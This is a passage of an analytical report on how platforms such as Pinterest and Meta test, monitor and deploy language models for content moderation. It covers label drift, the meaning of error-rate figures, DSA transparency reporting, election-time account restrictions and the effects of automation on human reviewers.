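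*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this in a system that looks for low-quality content rather than policy violations. People review the items that a model escalates, but they see the items it passes mainly through audits. The system records each item's chance of an audit and weights the results accordingly. The researchers tested monthly updates to the model on six months of past data. They measured the share of low-quality items it would miss in the next month if it passed half of all items. On average, it missed 21.7% without updates, 17.7% with updates on a random sample of past examples, and 13.3% with updates on a controlled mix of representative, uncertain and recent examples. Before training, software checked that the mix did not differ too much from live traffic.

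After training on its known errors, a model missed 71.9% of low-quality items in the final month, when passing half of the items at random would miss 50%. Gao and colleagues think it learned from a distorted set of labels. Most of the errors that reviewers see are probably false alarms, because missed items rarely reach them, so the training would have pushed the model's high scores down. Xin and colleagues also favoured likely errors in their update, but they had labels for every comment, including the toxic ones that their model had missed.

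### Labels that come from models

Human review corrects a model less when reviewers copy its suggestions. In the earlier example of over-reliance, reviewers who accepted some of the model's answers unchecked were wrong on 16% of posts. This includes the 9% of posts where they accepted the model's mistakes, which would go back into its training data with a reviewer's approval.

When annotators see a model's answers before labelling, their labels can inflate the model's test scores. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, such labels raised the model's F1 by as much as 0.56 for some categories. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoided this by showing annotators the model's answers only after they had made their own judgement. The answers still helped at that stage by revealing some examples that people had overlooked.

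Platforms also train models on labels from other models, with little or no human review. Song and colleagues had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and settled differences by majority vote. The models agreed on 97.5% of these facts, but models with similar training can make the same mistakes. When people judged the test images without seeing the labels, their judgments matched 88% to 90% of the final decisions. Some of the mismatches must be human mistakes, but high agreement between models does not guarantee labels that people would accept.

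Explanations can also pass on mistakes. At Pinterest, a larger model writes a rationale for each human label, and a smaller model learns from both. The rationale has to support the label, so if the label is wrong, the larger model writes a false justification. Another model therefore checks the rationales before they enter the training data. In a sample, it flagged 7.8% as unfaithful, and 44.4% of those appeared to come from bad labels. The check can therefore expose labelling mistakes too, although it depends on a model's judgement.

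### How Pinterest tests for drift

When a policy changes, Pinterest's specialists relabel the existing reference set under the new text. Tian and colleagues compare each item's old and new labels to see what the change does before anyone updates a model. Pinterest then scores all its reviewers and models against the new labels only.

Gains on new rules can hide a labeller's losses on the rules that did not change, although Tian and colleagues say the overall score is enough to reveal such losses. Suppose a policy change alters 100 of 1,000 labels. With its old prompt, a model gets 810 of the 900 unchanged items and 20 of the 100 changed ones right, for a score of 83.0%. With a new prompt, it gets 765 and 80 right, for 84.5%, but makes 45 more mistakes on the unchanged items. Because Pinterest keeps both the old and new labels, it could easily report scores for changed and unchanged items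 separately.

The map also shows which training labels need attention. If nearly all the changed items involve medical nudity, the platform can relabel that part of its training data and keep the rest. But specialists chose the reference set with the old policy in mind, so it may contain few examples of content that only the new policy prohibits.

Song and colleagues' method stores facts about each image, so software can relabel the images under a new rule without anyone looking at them again. This works only if the stored facts cover everything the new rule mentions. It may also produce harsher labels than asking people directly whether an image breaks the rule, as happened in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments.

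Pinterest runs two regular tests between policy changes. One looks for technical faults by repeatedly running the same LLM and prompt on the same version of the reference set, so a different score suggests a bug or a change in the model. Because the reference set stays the same, this test can't detect changes in what people post. It can also miss a fault that corrects as many errors as it introduces, unless Pinterest compares the individual decisions as well as the score.

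To detect changes in content, Pinterest scores the LLM on the newest items in the reference set. If the score drops a lot, Pinterest investigates and may write a new prompt. But Pinterest deliberately picks new items that are unlike those already in the set, so the LLM may do worse on them even if content on the platform has not changed. Having ordinary reviewers label the same items would help separate the two explanations, since their scores should also fall if the new items are harder.

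Human checks on Pinterest's daily prevalence sample show how well the LLM performs on ordinary traffic. If the same kind of widely seen violation keeps appearing in the samples, specialists decide whether it comes from an unclear policy, a new threat or a mistake by the LLM. An unclear policy calls for clearer wording, a new threat for better enforcement, and an LLM mistake for a better prompt.

### When the experts drift too

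These tests rely on the experts' labels being right, so they can't detect a change in the experts. Suppose a platform's specialists slowly become more tolerant of revealing swimwear while the policy stays the same. New items in the reference set will have more lenient labels, and engineers will adjust their prompts to match. Measured prevalence will then fall, and all the scores will look good.

Comparing experts with each other doesn't reveal drift if they have all drifted together. The experts who labelled the posts for *Case as Judge* had to reach more than 95% agreement in blind checks, but such checks only compare people working at the same time.

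A platform can check whether its experts have started to read the policy differently by mixing year-old items into their current work without showing them the old labels. The items should come from parts of the policy that have not changed since. Some labels will change anyway because people are not perfectly consistent, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If experts change 20 of 200 labels, ten in each direction, the cause is probably ordinary inconsistency. If 18 of the 20 go from "violating" to "permitted", chance is a very unlikely explanation. The people who wrote the rule can then decide whether the new reading is better. If it is, they should add it to the policy so that reviewers and models can follow it.

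The policy can also drift towards the system. Neumann and colleagues warn that people may reword rules to suit the model. The system would then score better against the current policy even if the reworded rule served its purpose less well. To guard against this, a platform can have someone who is not responsible for the scores compare each revision with the policy goal.

Relabelling old items also can't expose a mistake the experts have made from the start, because their old and new labels will match. Someone from outside has to find it, as the Oversight Board did in the child-marriage case.

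## What happened when platforms moved decisions to models

Outside scrutiny matters most when a single change by a platform affects millions of decisions, as Meta's did in 2026. The company had been preparing for at least a year. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) quotes Meta's claim that LLMs were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". Meta was also using them to clear posts it was confident did not break its rules, which gave reviewers more time for other posts.

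In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026), Meta said it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It planned to use the systems across its apps once they consistently did better than its existing methods. By June, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta's goal was to automate at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year.

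According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These decisions should help a model recognise wrongful removals but will include few of the violations that Meta missed. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A test of one model provides little evidence about the other, so anyone publishing results needs to name the model they tested.

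### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

In March, Meta reported early results from its new systems. They found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. One system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. This figure is the closest to a policy goal because it measures what people saw.

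Meta reports smaller gains overall, with its models making 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and finding 10% more violations. If these tests are comparable with the early ones, the models must have found less than 10% more violations on average in areas other than sexual solicitation, and may have done worse than people in some.

The two averages also don't show whether the models wrongly remove fewer posts than reviewers do. Suppose reviewers find 800 of 1,000 violations and remove 100 permitted posts. The models would find 10% more violations, or 880, but the number of wrongful removals depends on what Meta counts as a mistake.

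| | Reviewers | Models, if only wrongful removals are mistakes | Models, if missed violations are mistakes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Permitted posts wrongly removed | 100 | 87 | 141 |

In the last column, total mistakes fall by 13%, from 300 to 261, but wrongful removals rise by 41%. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's statement to the Guardian, which refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content". That wording fits the middle column better, but Meta could show which column applies by publishing the two kinds of mistake separately.

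The comparison also depends on which people the models outperformed. It is easier to outperform a hurried contractor than a specialist or the majority vote of three reviewers. If the test's correct answers came from the same kind of appeal decisions the models were trained on, the models also had an advantage unrelated to understanding the policy. A fair test would use labels from policy experts who had not seen the models' or the reviewers' decisions.

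A lower error rate can still produce more mistakes if the number of decisions grows. If cheaper review led Meta to make twice as many decisions, 13% fewer mistakes per decision would still mean 74% more mistakes in total. In 2025, Meta may instead have made fewer mistakes without lowering its error rate. It reported halving its wrongful takedowns, but EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* notes that total removals fell by as much as 50% over the same period. If both fell by half, each removal was as likely to be wrong as before.

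### What employees report

Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account in November 2026. According to Harrison Dupré, they said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said users find it harder to get mistakes corrected, and some teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff. People who spoke to the Financial Times made similar complaints about the removal of harmless posts, and said Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

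These accounts can't establish an error rate, because employees hear about the cases that go wrong and some may fear for their jobs. But their claims about languages could be true even if Meta's average is also correct. Suppose a test has 900 decisions in English and 100 in other languages. Reviewers get 10% of each wrong, which is 90 mistakes in English and 10 in other languages, and the models make 87 mistakes in total. If 20 of the models' mistakes were outside English, twice as many as the reviewers made, only 67 would be in English. The overall error rate would fall even though moderation in other languages got worse.

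Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its previous coverage of around 80 languages. The announcement doesn't show how much coverage grew, because it compares a share of people with a number of languages. Neither figure measures how well Meta moderates content in those languages.

Measuring the difference would be affordable. Experts could estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 3 percentage points by checking about 400 removals in one language. Doing this for 80 languages would take about 32,000 checks, a small task for a company with $201 billion in annual revenue. The comparison would be fairer if reviewers and models labeled the same posts. Estimating the rate of missed violations would require larger samples.

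Other platforms have published more detailed results, though mostly for narrower uses of models. Google's results for image ads and Pinterest's comparisons with a trained reviewer don't show what happens when a platform replaces most of its human reviews with models in a few months.

### When a mistake lasts 90 minutes

An average also gives a wrongly hidden joke the same weight as a wrongly suspended political campaign. In October 2026, several mistaken restrictions affected election campaigns, and Meta largely blamed its automated systems.

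On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a day of action to encourage early voting. The suspension lasted about 90 minutes, and organisers could not access the account for several hours afterwards. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, it said its network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts.

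In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted sharing of some of his posts. It also said that Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that the company had restricted Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which it thought undermined Meta's explanation.

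None of these cases shows an LLM misreading a content policy, because a security system acted against No Kings and the translation tool wasn't making moderation decisions. They are better evidence of how much timing matters. Restoring an account the next day doesn't give a campaign back the audience it lost the day before. Meta told the Brazilian court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, although two hours could still have been too slow for No Kings.

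The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms had disclosed little about how automated moderation systems work or how the platforms test them. According to Wallace, the institute's October report called it "an untested proposition" to rely on these systems as the main form of oversight during an election. A platform could test this beforehand by running the models on posts from an earlier election and having experts check every restriction on candidates, parties and news organisations. It could then publish how many accounts it wrongly restricted and for how long.

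### What outsiders can check in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. A common template took effect in July 2025, and the first reports to use it cover the second half of that year. That period predates Meta's March announcement, so the reports could provide a baseline for judging the change. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists other required information, including the share of decisions automated fully or partly, the outcomes of appeals, and the number of moderators.

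"Error rate" can refer to very different calculations. Suppose an automated system screens a million posts and removes 10,000, including 1,000 that are permitted. It also misses 5,000 violations. Authors appeal 1,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 300.

| What the platform calls its error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Reversed removals ÷ appealed removals | 30% |
| Wrongful removals ÷ all removals | 10% |
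| Reversed removals ÷ all removals | 3% |
| Wrongful removals and missed violations ÷ all posts | 0.6% |
| Wrongful removals ÷ all posts | 0.1% |

The system is the same in every row. Its accuracy is 99.4%, even though it misses 36% of violations. Differences like these explain how Meta could report that up to one in ten removals on Facebook was wrong and also that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content.

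Platforms using the common template report accuracy, precision and recall by service and language, which removes some of this confusion. But two platforms can report the same metric using different samples and different people to decide the right answers. A platform that samples only posts its model flagged, for example, will report an inflated recall. Each platform would have to publish how it chose its sample, how common violations were in it, and who labelled it before their error rates could be meaningfully compared.

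The EU also has a public database in which platforms record the reasons for individual moderation decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected 630 million of these records from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. The records list the action taken and the grounds for it, but they don't include the content or identify the post, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether a decision was right.

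The counts also have gaps and delays. Platforms must submit records without undue delay, and Snapchat and LinkedIn generally did so on the day of the decision. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days, and its median delay was 17.6 days. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. Researchers following moderation during a short election campaign could have received much of the data after the vote.

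All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, according to Trujillo and colleagues. Some of the figures look implausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even if all the country's businesses and its average number of foreign tourists are added to the population, YouTube's figure is 65% too high.

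The databases and reports can also differ on how much moderation is automated. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, while the platforms did not record their decisions as fully automated in the database. Platforms may be using different definitions. If a person approves a policy and a model applies it to a million posts, or a model removes a post because a reviewer once removed a copy, people could reasonably disagree about whether the decision was automated. Until platforms agree on a definition, outsiders will have trouble measuring how far Meta's transition has gone.

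Changes in volume are easier to see. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science cites research by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The reduction followed changes to Meta's policies and approach to moderation. It could mean many fewer wrongful removals, many more missed violations, or both, and the number of decisions isn't enough to tell which. It also complicates any before-and-after study of the models, because it came shortly before Meta moved moderation decisions to them.

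Independent audits, which the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to commission, could fill some of the gaps because auditors can examine data that the public never sees. However, KPMG (2026) found that Temu and XNXX, which the Commission had designated as very large platforms in mid-2024, had not published an audit report by December 2025. An audit would also test the models only if independent experts labeled a fresh sample of decisions, which is much harder than confirming that a platform published an error rate.

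### The Oversight Board and civil society

The Oversight Board supports the use of LLMs in principle but wants much more evidence. After Meta's March announcement, the Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also warned that models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which would include posts like the South Carolina caption. They urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

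In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that will lead to industry-wide guidance. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to answer questions that others can't answer from public data. But confidentiality limits how far anyone else can check its conclusions. If the final report gives error counts by language and describes the test sample, readers can judge the evidence for themselves.

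A separate Oversight Board decision in 2026, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, dealt with the permanent disabling of an account. It drew more than 750 public comments, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought it was wrong. Many said that the decisions seemed automatic, even on appeal. These comments are limited evidence because people with a grievance are more likely to comment, they can't see how Meta made a decision, and some of them probably dealt with its older systems. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, also reported in July that people who appealed against mistaken bans often had to deal with more AI. Meta had said in March that humans would keep a key role in such appeals.

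The Board asked platforms to tell users what part automation played in a decision to disable their account, and to give priority to human review in edge cases. That would help, but only when the platform recognises an edge case. If a model wrongly classifies a family photograph as child abuse with high confidence, its score won't mark the case as borderline. For penalties as serious as losing an account, it would be safer to offer human review to anyone who appeals, whatever the model's confidence.

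Meta should have acted sooner against the account in this case, whose owner had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew, and it missed them on the first review. SMEX, a digital rights group, sees this as part of Meta's continuing failure to deal with serious harassment, despite its automated moderation and user reporting. In its comments on the Board's research, CyberWell (2026), which monitors online antisemitism, said it wants platforms to deal with inconsistent enforcement against accounts that have large audiences and repeatedly spread hateful content.

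Such complaints are also part of the case for models. A journalist shouldn't need friends at Meta to get a death threat reviewed, and a model could examine every reported threat within minutes, no matter who reported it. It would apply the same policy text to popular and unknown accounts, unless Meta built in exceptions. Meta argues that AI helps it apply human judgement more consistently across billions of posts. A platform can test this by giving a model copies of the same post from accounts with different names, languages and audience sizes, and counting how often the decision changes. Such consistency is an improvement over a system that depends on personal connections, but a single model also repeats its mistakes consistently.

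### Whether reviewers benefit

Reviewing violent and abusive material can harm people, and sparing them that harm is one of the strongest arguments for automation. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to technology, and Aswad and colleagues count this as a potential benefit. Working conditions can add to the harm. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta has outsourced moderation to teams in Kenya, and that critics have called its longtime partner Sama a sweatshop for how it treats its poorly paid staff.

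But the same change that spares reviewers from this work can also eliminate their jobs. According to heise online, Meta will cut contractors first, by not renewing their agreements. The Financial Times' sources said automation would save Meta billions of dollars, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a Reuters investigation into a company-wide plan to hand much of employees' work to AI agents. Meta abandoned the most aggressive part when the technology fell short of expectations. The plan covered much more than moderation, so it doesn't show how accurately the models apply content rules, but it is a reason not to cut review teams based on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

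Some people will still have to look at the worst material. Experts need to label it for training and reference sets, and reviewers need to check the models' decisions and hear appeals. If a much smaller team did all of this, total exposure would fall, but exposure per person could rise. A platform that cites reviewers' welfare as a reason for automation should therefore publish how many hours each remaining reviewer spends on graphic content and what support it gives those who leave.
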